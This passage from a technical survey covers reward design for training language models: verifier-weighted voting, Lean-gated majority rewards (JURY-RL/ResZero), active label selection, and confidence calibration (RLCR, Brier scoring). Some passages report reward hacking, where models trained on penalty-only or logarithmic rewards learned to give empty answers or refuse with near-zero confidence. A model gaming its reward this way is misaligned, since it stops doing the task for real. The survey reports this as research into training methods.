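| Best beam search, with a vote | 60.7% | 217 |
| Guided generation, $\alpha = 1$ | 59.5% | 195 |
| Guided generation, $\alpha = 10$ | 63.1% | 290 |
| Guided generation, $\alpha = 20$ | 62.5% | 308 |

Comparing plain and weighted voting is the cleanest test of whether scores improve a vote, since both use the same number of responses. Weighting added 3.2 points. Guided generation with $\alpha = 10$ added another 3.7, though part of that gain depends on how the weighted vote combines step scores. Using each response's lowest step score instead of the product of them all raised weighted voting to 61.1%.

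Weighted voting achieves these gains with more than five times as much computation as plain voting on the same number of responses, because the verifier is almost five times the size of the model it checks. The table doesn't show how accurate plain voting would be with the same amount of computation. Going from five responses to 25 raised plain voting's accuracy from 53.0% to 56.2%, but more votes won't help if wrong answers already lead on the remaining questions.

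The verifier was trained on mathematics problems, and its scores were less useful elsewhere. With 25 responses, weighting added 4.9 points on OlympiadBench but only 0.2 on logic puzzles. With five responses, it lowered accuracy from 54.6% to 51.4% on the puzzles.

Sampling in proportion to the scores was more reliable than always keeping the highest-scoring candidates. On OlympiadBench and the science questions, beam search got worse when it considered more candidates, because a wider search is more likely to find a response that the verifier overrates. Guided generation was more stable, including when Fadeeva and colleagues added random noise to the scores. Its responses were also more varied, so at least one was right on 52 of 100 OlympiadBench problems with $\alpha = 5$, compared with 43 for beam search guided by $V$ alone.

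Verifier scores can still overturn a correct majority. One question asks whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page that runs from "parrot" to "property". The correct answer is yes, because "pink" falls between them alphabetically. Of three sampled responses, two answered yes and one answered no. The verifier gave the two correct responses scores of 0.001 and 0.074 and the wrong one 0.416, so the weighted vote chose no, and guided generation made the same mistake. The low scores had some basis, because neither correct response mentioned alphabetical order and one argued for no even though it answered yes. The weighted vote treated the verifier's scores for the reasoning as evidence about the answer.

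How much influence to give the verifier therefore has to be determined by experiment. In tests on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks, accuracy was usually highest with $\alpha$ between 3 and 5, but 10 was best in the main experiment, and Fadeeva and colleagues also describe 10 to 20 as a good default range. They expect the best value to depend on the task, the model and the verifier, and suggest tuning it for new settings. Tuning requires some questions with known answers, although the method needs no answer key for the questions it then solves.

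## Rewarding the majority only after a proof or a true label

With weighted voting, the trainer still rewards a winning answer on every prompt, even when the evidence for it is weak. A stricter rule rewards the majority answer only after a proof or a true label confirms it. *JURY-RL* (April 2026), by a team at Alibaba and Zhejiang University, applies this rule to mathematics. The model's most common answer earns a positive reward only if the proof checker Lean accepts a proof of it.

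The team checks only the most popular answer to each question, which saves time. When they also checked the second and third most popular answers, final accuracy stayed at about 72%.

### From a question to a Lean proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step of a proof follows by the rules of logic. Lean can't process a question in ordinary English, so the question and its proposed answer first need translating into a formal statement. Doing this translation by machine is called *autoformalisation*.

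One problem in *JURY-RL* is to find the maximum of $xy(72 - 3x - 4y)$, where $x$ and $y$ are positive and $3x + 4y < 72$. The proposed answer is 1152. The formal statement is that 1152 is the least upper bound of the expression's values under those conditions. The proof shows that $x = 8$ and $y = 6$ give 1152, and that nothing larger is possible because $3x$, $4y$ and $72 - 3x - 4y$ add up to 72 and their product is largest when all three are 24. A language model that judged the same answer without Lean made a mistake by assuming that $x$ and $y$ were equal.

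One language model writes up to eight translations, a second checks them against the original question and selects one, and a third makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, stopping as soon as Lean accepts one. Each model has 32 billion parameters.

If no attempt succeeds, the check is inconclusive. The answer may be wrong, but the translation may also have failed, or the prover may have missed a proof. The system never tries to prove an answer wrong. It confirmed about 30% of the right majority answers with one attempt and 88% with 16. Translation also fails more often on harder mathematics. The first model wrote a valid Lean statement for 95% of MATH-500 problems but only 67% of AIME 2025 problems.

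A successful proof is strong evidence that an answer is right, but only 84.5% of the answers that passed were right, mainly because a proof can be sound while its formal statement differs from the question. Gupta and Joshi also describe this weakness of Lean checks.

### Why the fallback matters

When training of Qwen2.5-7B began, the system found no proof for 47% of the majority answers. The trainer therefore needs a second rule for almost half the prompts. With $\delta = 1$ for a successful proof and $\delta = 0$ otherwise, the reward is

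$$r_i = \delta\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = \text{maj}] + (1 - \delta)\, r_i^{\text{fallback}}$$

If the fallback also rewards the majority, the two terms give the same reward and $\delta$ cancels out. This leaves plain majority voting, in which the proof has no effect.

If the fallback instead gives every rollout zero, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from these prompts. This avoids strengthening an unproved answer, but it wastes nearly half the data. Training on the remaining prompts always rewards a majority, so the model's answers can still become less varied.

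*JURY-RL* proposes a third option, ResZero (short for "residual-zero"). It slightly penalises the unproved majority and divides a reward among the other answers. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the rollouts and $c$ the strength of the penalty:

$$r_i^{\text{ResZero}} = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{if rollout } i \text{ gives the majority answer} \\ \alpha\,(z_i - \bar{z}) + c\alpha^2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

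For a minority rollout, $z_i$ is the share of the *other* minority rollouts that give the same answer, and $\bar{z}$ is the average of $z_i$ over the minority. The term $c\alpha^2$ shifts all the rewards so that they add up to zero.

### Eight rollouts split 5, 2 and 1

The clock question has this split. Five of its rollouts end in 24, two in the right answer, 22, and one in 23. Suppose Lean accepts no proof of 24. Then $\alpha = 5/8$, and we use $c = 0.01$, as the team did in its experiments.

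Each rollout for 22 is compared with the two other minority rollouts, and one of them has the same answer, so $z = 1/2$. The rollout for 23 matches neither of the others, so $z = 0$. The average is $\bar{z} = 1/3$, and the shift is $0.01 \times (5/8)^2 = 0.0039$.

| Final answer | Rollouts | ResZero reward | Advantage with ResZero | Advantage with majority reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 (wrong) | 5 | −0.0023 | −0.03 | +0.77 |
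| 22 (true) | 2 | +0.1081 | +1.20 | −1.29 |
| 23 (wrong) | 1 | −0.2044 | −2.26 | −1.29 |

The rewards add up to zero:

$$5(-0.00234) + 2(0.10807) - 0.20443 = 0$$

This holds for any split. The differences $z_i - \bar{z}$ sum to zero within the minority. The penalty subtracts $c\alpha$ from each of the $\alpha G$ majority rollouts, and the shift adds $c\alpha^2$ to each of the $G$ rollouts, so both total $c\alpha^2 G$ and cancel.

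In this example ResZero pushes the model towards the right answer only because 22 had more votes than 23. If 23 had received two votes and 22 one, ResZero would have rewarded 23 instead. ResZero therefore still relies on agreement within the minority, and it can give a positive reward to an unverified answer.

The penalty $c\alpha$ grows with agreement, as does the gap between the majority's reward and the average reward of the others, which is the same size. The majority's net reward behaves differently, because the shift grows too:

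| Votes for the majority | Penalty $c\alpha$ | Majority's net reward | Average reward of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 0.0050 | −0.0025 | +0.0025 |
| 5 of 8 | 0.0063 | −0.0023 | +0.0039 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.0075 | −0.0019 | +0.0056 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.0088 | −0.0011 | +0.0077 |
| 8 of 8 | 0.0100 | 0 | – |

GRPO then rescales these small numbers. If seven rollouts agree and one differs, each majority rollout gets an advantage of −0.38 and the dissenter gets +2.65, whatever the value of $c$. These are the advantages from majority voting with the signs reversed. When the majority is strong, ResZero therefore works mostly by making the dissenting answer more likely. A unanimous group still provides no signal.

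### When the penalised majority was right

The same rule does harm when the majority is right but Lean accepts no proof. If five rollouts had correctly answered 22 and two had answered 24, ResZero would have rewarded 24.

We can estimate how often this happens from the figures for Qwen2.5-7B. The majority was right on 50.9% of prompts at the start and 67.9% after 400 steps, while the share with a proof rose from 53.0% to 70.7%. If the system confirmed 88% of the right majorities throughout, 100 prompts would divide as follows:

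| Majority answer | Start | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Proved and right | 45 | 60 |
| Proved but wrong | 8 | 11 |
| Unproved but right | 6 | 8 |
| Unproved and wrong | 41 | 21 |

At the start, about 13% of the majorities that ResZero penalises are right. By step 400, the figure is 28%, because the model makes fewer mistakes while the prover still fails to prove some right answers. A larger penalty, $c = 0.1$, slightly lowered accuracy, which is consistent with harm from penalising right answers. The same questions may also be affected repeatedly, because the system stores its verification results to save time, so a right answer that goes unproved once may go unproved each time the question comes up again.

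ResZero also has few chances to promote a right answer. At the start, the majority was wrong on 49.1% of prompts, but a right answer appeared in the minority on only 7.6%. On the rest, any answer that ResZero rewarded was wrong too. ResZero therefore probably helps mainly by stopping the model from settling on one unproved answer, so that the right one can still appear later. Without the penalty ($c = 0$), the number of different answers per problem fell sharply during training.

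### Results on three models

The team trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The table shows average accuracy in percent over nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four across code, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
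| Proof, otherwise random answer | 30.14 | 27.80 | 37.03 |
| Proof, otherwise majority | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Proof, otherwise nothing | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Proof, otherwise ResZero | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True labels | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

JURY-RL had a higher average score than majority voting on all three models and came within 0.4 points of training on true labels, with 35.40 against 35.56 on the smallest model. The gaps on some individual tests were larger. With Qwen2.5-7B, training on true labels scored higher on AIME 2024 (18.3% against 13.8%) and AIME 2025 (11.3% against 7.5%), while JURY-RL scored five points higher on a test of general knowledge.

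JURY-RL did better than true labels when the model had several attempts at each mathematics problem. The smallest model found at least one right answer on 59.4% of problems on average with JURY-RL, 55.4% with true labels and 52.5% with majority voting. When unproved answers received no reward, the figure was 48.0%, slightly below the untrained model's 49.6%. So the fallback reward for unproved answers helped keep the model's answers varied.

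One comparison makes the size of these gains uncertain. Rewarding the majority with or without a proof is the same rule as plain majority voting, yet it scored 4.4 points lower on the smaller Qwen model and 7.3 points lower on the larger one, and both models scored zero on AIME. *JURY-RL* attributes the low scores to reinforcing unverified majorities, but plain voting reinforces them just as much. Either the runs differed in some other way, or training on majority votes is so unstable that two runs of the same method can end with very different scores. JURY-RL's lead over majority voting on those models was only 2.8 and 2.5 points, so measuring it well would take repeated runs.

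The proofs also take time. A training step with true labels took about 100 seconds, and checking a batch of entirely new answers with Lean added about 200 seconds. This extra time falls as the model repeats answers whose results the system has stored. A language-model judge with 72 billion parameters added 80 seconds, but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were right.

### Choosing which labels to buy

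Many questions can't practically be translated into a formal language, but a person may be able to answer some of them. Simply combining a few labelled questions with training on the model's own confidence may not help much. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started with 1,000 labelled questions and added 3,000 unlabelled ones with an entropy reward, and accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

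They did better by choosing which unlabelled questions to train on. During training, they tracked the share of each question's rollouts that matched the label, or the majority answer if there was no label. They then trained on the unlabelled questions whose curves most resembled those of the labelled ones. With the same 4,000 questions, average accuracy was 3.2 points higher than with the labelled questions alone. But agreement on a wrong answer can also rise smoothly, so a similar curve doesn't prove that the majority is right.

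In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) choose which questions to label during training. They call this reinforcement learning with active verifiable rewards, or RLAVR. At each step the model answers a batch of questions, and the trainer gets true answers for a few of them and can use majority votes for the rest.

Their measure of a label's value is the *Corrective Advantage Gap*, the distance between the advantages with the true label ($A$) and those with the majority label ($\tilde{A}$):

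$$s = \|A - \tilde{A}\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{G} (A_i - \tilde{A}_i)^2}$$

On the clock question, the true label changes the advantage of each rollout for 24 from +0.77 to −0.58, of each rollout for 22 from −1.29 to +1.73, and of the rollout for 23 from −1.29 to −0.58. The gap is

$$s = \sqrt{5(1.35)^2 + 2(3.02)^2 + (0.71)^2} \approx 5.28$$

This is close to the maximum for eight rollouts, 5.66. In the simplest case, where the rollouts' gradients have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between the two updates is $1 - s^2/2G$, or −0.75 here, so the majority vote would push the model in nearly the opposite direction from the true label.

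The gap is zero if the majority is right, since the true label would change nothing. It is also zero if all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, because neither label then produces an update. If the majority is wrong but not unanimous, and no rollout is right, the gap is 2.83. The true label then prevents a harmful update, but there is no right answer to reinforce. True labels are most valuable when the majority is wrong and a minority is right.

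### Two classifiers and a 20% budget

The trainer can't calculate the gap without first obtaining the true answer. Wang and colleagues therefore predict the gap with CARE, a method that uses two small neural networks. Their inputs include the model's internal activations, the lengths of its responses and how the votes divide.

The first classifier estimates the probability that the majority answer is right. The trainer keeps the majority label for the questions with the highest estimates, usually the top 25% of the batch, and multiplies each question's advantages by its estimated probability.

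For each remaining question, the second classifier predicts how many of the rollouts outside the majority are right, which is enough to calculate an expected gap. The trainer obtains labels for the questions with the largest expected gaps, up to a limit of 20%, and drops the others. More than half of the questions therefore have no effect on the model's update.

Both classifiers learn from the labels the trainer obtains. After a warm-up, all of these labels come from questions where the first classifier did not accept the majority answer. The first classifier therefore gets no correction when it accepts a wrong majority answer, so it could keep accepting wrong answers of the same kind.

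The table gives average accuracy in percent after training on DAPO mathematics problems or on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles. "Largest true gap" is an idealised comparison that uses the correct answers to choose which labels to obtain.

| Model and task | Majority vote | 20% random labels | 20% with largest true gap | CARE, 20% | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
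| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, puzzles | 3.6 | 6.4 | 14.7 | 21.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, puzzles | 26.3 | 29.6 | 71.4 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, puzzles | 9.4 | 10.5 | 82.9 | 91.0 | 92.7 |

### Why random labels did not prevent collapse

Buying labels for randomly chosen questions wastes some of them on questions where the majority is already right. Suppose 32 of the 64 questions in a batch have wrong majorities and the trainer buys 13 labels. Choosing questions at random corrects 6.5 errors on average, while choosing only questions with wrong majorities corrects 13.

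Which errors the labels correct also matters. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues obtained labels only for questions with wrong majorities, so every selection strategy corrected errors. Training still collapsed when they chose among those questions at random, by the spread of the votes or by the model's average token probability. Choosing the questions with the largest gaps largely prevented the collapse, probably because those labels replace the most misleading updates with ones that strengthen a correct answer.

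They also left out every question whose majority answer was wrong, which kept training stable. Wrong votes were therefore the main cause of the collapse in these runs, even though Wilson and Huang found that the errors from such votes can largely cancel within a single batch.

Good targeting doesn't explain all of CARE's success. CARE beat the idealised method in every row, although it only predicted the gaps. The idealised method trained on majority votes for the other 80% of questions, and many of those votes were wrong, whereas CARE dropped most of the doubtful questions. On mathematics with the smallest model, labelling the questions with the largest true gaps eased the collapse but scored no better than plain voting. Labels for randomly chosen questions also worked better when Wang and colleagues trained on the labelled questions alone.

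CARE's networks are small, and it took only 8% more training time than training on randomly chosen labelled questions alone. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, CARE needed labels for 40% of the mathematics questions to match full labelling. Wang and colleagues tested no model above eight billion parameters and tuned the share of trusted majorities by hand for each model and task.

### Certify or decline without training

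Checks on a model's reasoning can also be used to decide which answers to give a user, without changing the model. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues compared this approach with agreement in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (November 2026). Their system rewrites a solution as a series of steps, each with a stated justification. Language models judge the steps, and the system then either certifies the answer or declines to give one. The system does not use Lean, so a certified answer has no formal proof.

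The main test used 100 GPQA science questions and models with 14 and 20 billion parameters. *Coverage* is the share of attempts that end in an answer, and precision is calculated only over those answers.

| Method | Coverage | Precision | Output tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 100% | 56.3% | 5,284 |
| Certified steps | 35% | 87.6% | 44,761 |
| Eight responses, all the same | 35% | 82.9% | about 42,300 |
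| Thirty responses, all that gave an answer the same | 41% | 92.7% | about 158,500 |

At equal coverage and nearly equal output, certification was 4.8 points more precise than agreement. But the 95% interval runs from −8.2 to 18.5 points, so we can't tell from this experiment which method is better. The judges also read about 71,600 tokens per question. If we count those too, the same number of tokens would be enough for 19 responses instead of eight. Thirty responses gave higher precision and coverage than certification, using 1.57 times as many tokens in total.

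Certification reached 94.7% precision on AIME 2025, compared with 48.9% accuracy for a single response, but it certified only 19 of 90 attempts. On MATH-500, the model was already right 96.7% of the time, so certification had little room to help. It raised precision to 98.5% and reduced coverage to 86.7%.

As with Lean, answers were often declined for reasons unrelated to whether they were wrong. In a separate run on 100 questions, 12 attempts ended in errors, and 67 of the other 88 never reached a judge, mostly because the system had failed to write the solution in the required form. A trainer who treated every declined answer as wrong would mostly penalise formatting failures.

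Gupta and colleagues also had outside language models judge whether the certified GPQA solutions were valid, without giving them the answer key. The model that reviewed all 105 solutions accepted 67.6% of them, although 87.6% had the right final answer. It rejected the reasoning in 25 solutions whose answers were right. No person checked these verdicts, and the model received a shortened version of each solution, so some of the gaps it reported may have been caused by the shortening.

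## Training stated confidence to match verifier results

Certification gives a user either an answer or nothing. A model can instead give every answer with a stated probability $q$ that the answer is correct, and a trainer can use a verifier to teach the model to state accurate probabilities.

This training rewards a model more when its stated confidence fits the verifier's result, whereas self-derived rewards increase with confidence even when the answer is wrong. If the verifier rejects the answer 24 to the clock question, then among the rollouts that answer 24, the least confident one gets the highest reward.

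The outcome that stated confidence is trained to match also matters. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes faithful confidence, which matches the model's own uncertainty, from factual confidence, which matches correctness. A model that stated 62.5% confidence in 24 because five of its eight rollouts agreed would be faithful but still badly wrong about the clock.

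### The Brier penalty

Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and assume for now that the verifier makes no mistakes. The Brier penalty is $(q - c)^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is smallest when $q = p$. The model therefore does best by stating the true probability. A penalty with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

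The trainer needs to know only the outcome $c$, not the probability $p$. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) gives this as a reason to use reinforcement learning, since supervised training would need an artificial target in place of $p$, which nobody can observe.

A random rollout on the clock question has a 25% chance of being right. The penalties for different stated probabilities are:

| Stated probability | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty when $p = 0.25$ |
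|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

Stating certainty in a wrong answer incurs the maximum penalty of 1, four times the penalty for stating 50%. Raising stated confidence from 50% to 95% lowers the penalty by about 0.25 if the answer is right and raises it by about 0.65 if it is wrong, so it lowers the average penalty only when such answers are right more than 72.5% of the time.

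The answer 24 is definitely wrong, but $p$ measures how often the model is right across all the cases it can't tell apart. If the model can't tell a wrong answer from answers that are usually right, the best it can do is state high confidence in all of them, including the wrong one.

### Adding a reward for being right

A model trained with the penalty alone can avoid it by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used only the penalty to train a model they had already trained to answer correctly. The model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

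Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), therefore adds the correctness reward:

$$r = c - (q - c)^2$$

This comes to $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, the form used in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026). When the model states $q = p$, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

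Some proper scoring rules don't work here. With the logarithmic score, the expected reward becomes $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is negative when $p$ is below about 0.65. In that range, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt. Damani and colleagues confirmed this on a toy task, predicting the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options. The model gave an invalid answer almost every time with the logarithmic score, but was right 34.4% of the time with the Brier score. On a realistic question-answering task, the logarithmic version didn't collapse but did slightly worse than the Brier version.

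That task was HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. For training, Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the essential paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model met many questions it had good reason to doubt. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, with expected calibration error on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
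|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR trained the model on verified outcomes from HotpotQA only. On that task, it nearly removed the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. The improvement partly carried over to other datasets, where RLCR halved the error but left a large gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy.

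Stated confidence can also weight votes when no verifier is available. If the five rollouts that answered 24 each had a stated confidence of 0.3 and the two that answered 22 each had 0.8, the right answer, 22, would win by 1.6 to 1.5. Damani and colleagues found that votes weighted this way were more accurate than plain majority votes across seven datasets.

### Separate rewards for the solution and the confidence

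GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, which creates a *credit-assignment* problem when one reward covers both the answer and the stated confidence. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question are wrong, seven state a confidence of 0.9 and one states 0.3. Their RLCR rewards are −0.81 and −0.09 respectively. Without division by the standard deviation, which Damani and colleagues also left out, the rollout that states 0.3 gets an advantage of +0.63 and the others get −0.09 each. Its reward is higher only because its confidence is lower, but the update also makes its wrong reasoning more probable.

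*Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, February 2026) proposes splitting each response into blocks with separate advantages, based on correctness for the solution tokens and on the Brier penalty for the confidence tokens. In the example, all eight solutions are equally wrong, so the advantage for the solution tokens is zero and training changes only the confidence tokens.

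The confidence block needs its own baseline because a stated 0.9 scores well after a right solution and badly after a wrong one. Comparing that score with the whole group's average mostly measures whether the solution was right. Pavlenko and colleagues compare the confidence scores of right rollouts only with those of other right rollouts, and do the same for wrong ones. They tested this by generating 32 confidence reports for each of 100 fixed solutions, and the split comparison came closest to the advantages calculated from those reports. The method is weaker when one outcome is rare. For example, if only one rollout in the group is right, its score is compared with itself, so its confidence tokens get no update.

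The table gives the result with RLCR, followed by the result with blockwise advantages.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 68.7% → 67.9% | 0.059 → 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, MATH-500 | 75.0% → 75.1% | 0.043 → 0.032 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, AIME 2023–25 | 9.4% → 9.5% | 0.092 → 0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 78.6% → 77.3% | 0.031 → 0.040 |
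| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2023–25 | 11.9% → 12.9% | 0.132 → 0.096 |

Neither method is consistently better. The stronger reason to use separate blocks is that they make other scoring rules safe to use. When Pavlenko and colleagues added the logarithmic score to the correctness reward in a single sum, the model often learned to refuse. In one response it said the answer was impossible to determine and stated a confidence of 0.001. With separate blocks, the same score can't reward a bad solution. The 7B base model trained this way reached 76.7% on MATH-500, though it needed twice as many training steps.

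*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two rewards, in a method called DCPO. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 40.0% after training on correctness alone, 32.8% with RLCR and 41.6% with DCPO. The drop with RLCR is only about two of 30 problems, and the average drop over five mathematics benchmarks was only 0.9 points. The paper's comparison of DCPO with and without the separation is a better test. Without the separation, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.258.

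Ma and colleagues argue that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident, but their proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target, which RLCR's reward does not. At the same stated confidence $q$, a right answer gets $2q$ more reward than a wrong one. For an overconfident model at $q = 0.9$, this gap is 1.8, compared with 1 under the plain correctness reward. At $q = 0.1$, it is only 0.2. RLCR may therefore encourage right answers too weakly on hard problems, where a calibrated model's stated confidence is low, although dividing by the rewards' standard deviation would offset some of this.

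### When the target is a partial score

If the verifier returns a partial score $s$ between 0 and 1, the average penalty becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-s)^2\big] = (q - \mathbb{E}[s])^2 + \text{Var}(s)$$

The best $q$ is now the expected score, which is generally not the probability of being correct. For a program that fails one of ten sound tests, an accurate confidence is 0. With $s = 0.9$ as the target, however, stating 0.9 gives a loss of 0 and stating 0 gives a loss of 0.81. Or suppose half of a model's programs pass all ten tests and are correct, while the rest pass nine. The probability of being correct is 50%, but training on the partial score would teach the model to state 95%.

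Putting $s$ in place of $c$ throughout RLCR also changes which programs the model prefers. At the best $q$, the expected reward is $\mathbb{E}[s] - \text{Var}(s)$, so the model pays for uncertainty about the score:

| Program | Expected reward using $s$ | Expected reward using $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always passes 9 of 10 tests | 0.90 | 0 |
| 80% chance of passing all 10, otherwise passes 5 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

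With the partial score, the model does best by writing the program that is certain to fail. Setting $c = 1$ only when every test passes fixes this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the usual calibration measures work directly once a threshold makes the check binary. For an essay graded on a rubric, the user may want to know the expected score, but then the number should be labeled as an expected score.

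With some fractional targets, stated confidence still means the probability of being right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a target halfway between a rollout's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of rollouts that are right. If two of eight are right, the target is 0.625 for those two and 0.125 for the other six. These targets average 0.25, which is the probability of being right, so the best $q$ for the question doesn't change.

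This also depends on squaring the error. As *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) explains, the average is the best forecast only under a certain family of penalties, which includes squared error. Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median. Ma and colleagues use absolute error with a similar mixed target. If five of eight rollouts are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight, the target is 0.81 for the right rollouts and 0.31 for the wrong ones. A model that can't tell its right solutions from its wrong ones would then do best to state 0.81, although its chance of being right is 0.625.

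### Targets that were almost all 95%

A model learns little from confidence targets that hardly vary, even if the targets are sound. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports this result from a preregistered experiment with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example responses, each with an answer and a stated confidence.

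To build the targets, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and counted how many were correct. A question with no correct answers got a target of 5%, one with ten got 95%, and the rest fell in between. Counting correct answers requires an answer key, so despite the paper's title, these targets don't measure agreement alone.

He then kept only the questions whose majority answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn to repeat wrong answers. That left 1,107 questions, and on 963 of them all ten samples had been correct. At least 87% of the questions therefore had a confidence target of 95%. The removed questions, including 729 with no correct sample, were the ones that could have taught the model when to state low confidence.

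After training, the model stated near-maximum confidence 98.4% of the time on 1,000 new questions, compared with 97.7% before training. The problem therefore mostly predated the training, which failed to fix it. The AUROC of the model's confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The registered plan required stopping after this result.

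Cacioli then tried an unplanned fix. He dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control run with the same targets shuffled among the questions scored 0.501, so the model had learned which questions called for lower confidence and not just a new format. But it almost always stated a confidence of 5% or 95%, probably because 85% of the questions had either zero or ten correct samples. Answers given 5% confidence were right 22.3% of the time and those given 95% were right 77.1% of the time, so both confidence levels were too extreme.

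Accuracy fell again, to 49.7%. Since it had fallen just as far with the filter, wrong answers in the training data probably weren't the main cause. The rescue used one model and one random seed, and Cacioli calls it exploratory.

### Giving reinforcement learning something to choose from

Reinforcement learning also needs a range of confidence values, because it can only reward values that the model states. Wang and colleagues sampled three reasoning models before training and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong.

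Training pushes on each confidence value in proportion to how often the model states it. Suppose answers are right 25% of the time and the model states either 0.95 or 0.25. If it states each half the time, the push towards 0.25 is 0.12. If it states 0.25 only 2% of the time, the push is 0.01, even though 0.25 is better than 0.95 by the same amount in both cases.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It uses the mixed targets described above, estimated from 50 responses per question. Since 61% of these targets were exactly 0 or 1, Wang and colleagues sampled the same number of responses for each target value. The model learned confidence from all the sampled responses but reasoning only from the correct ones. This addresses the concern behind Cacioli's filter without discarding the wrong answers.

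With Qwen3-8B, this first stage reduced calibration error for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. For RLCR, the error fell from 14.5 to 8.6 percentage points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on general reasoning, and accuracy rose slightly on both.

Wang and colleagues also report that, during training, RLCR without this stage reduced calibration error but didn't get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In their test results on the mathematics benchmarks, however, RLCR alone raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82, and adding the stage raised it to 0.86. A narrow range of starting confidence therefore seems to hinder reinforcement learning without blocking it completely.

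## What happens when the verifier is wrong

The Brier penalty teaches a model to state the probability that the verifier will accept its answer. This equals the probability of being right only if the verifier makes no mistakes. Let $\rho^+$ be the verifier's false positive rate (the share of wrong responses it accepts) and $\rho^-$ its false negative rate (the share of right responses it rejects). If an answer is right with probability $p$, the verifier accepts it with probability

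$$p(1-\rho^-) + (1-p)\rho^+ = \rho^+ + Jp, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If the verifier has a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 10%, $J$ is 0.7, and a model that is right 25% of the time learns to state 37.5% confidence.

$J$, known as Youden's index, is also the share of right responses that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong responses that it accepts. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong responses equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses more often than right ones. The code checks in T3RL had a $J$ of about 0.3.

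### Random errors

If the verifier's chance of error depends only on whether the response is right, $J$ scales the learning signal. For example, if 25% of the rollouts for a question are right, a right rollout scores on average $0.75J$ above the mean reward and a wrong one $0.25J$ below it.

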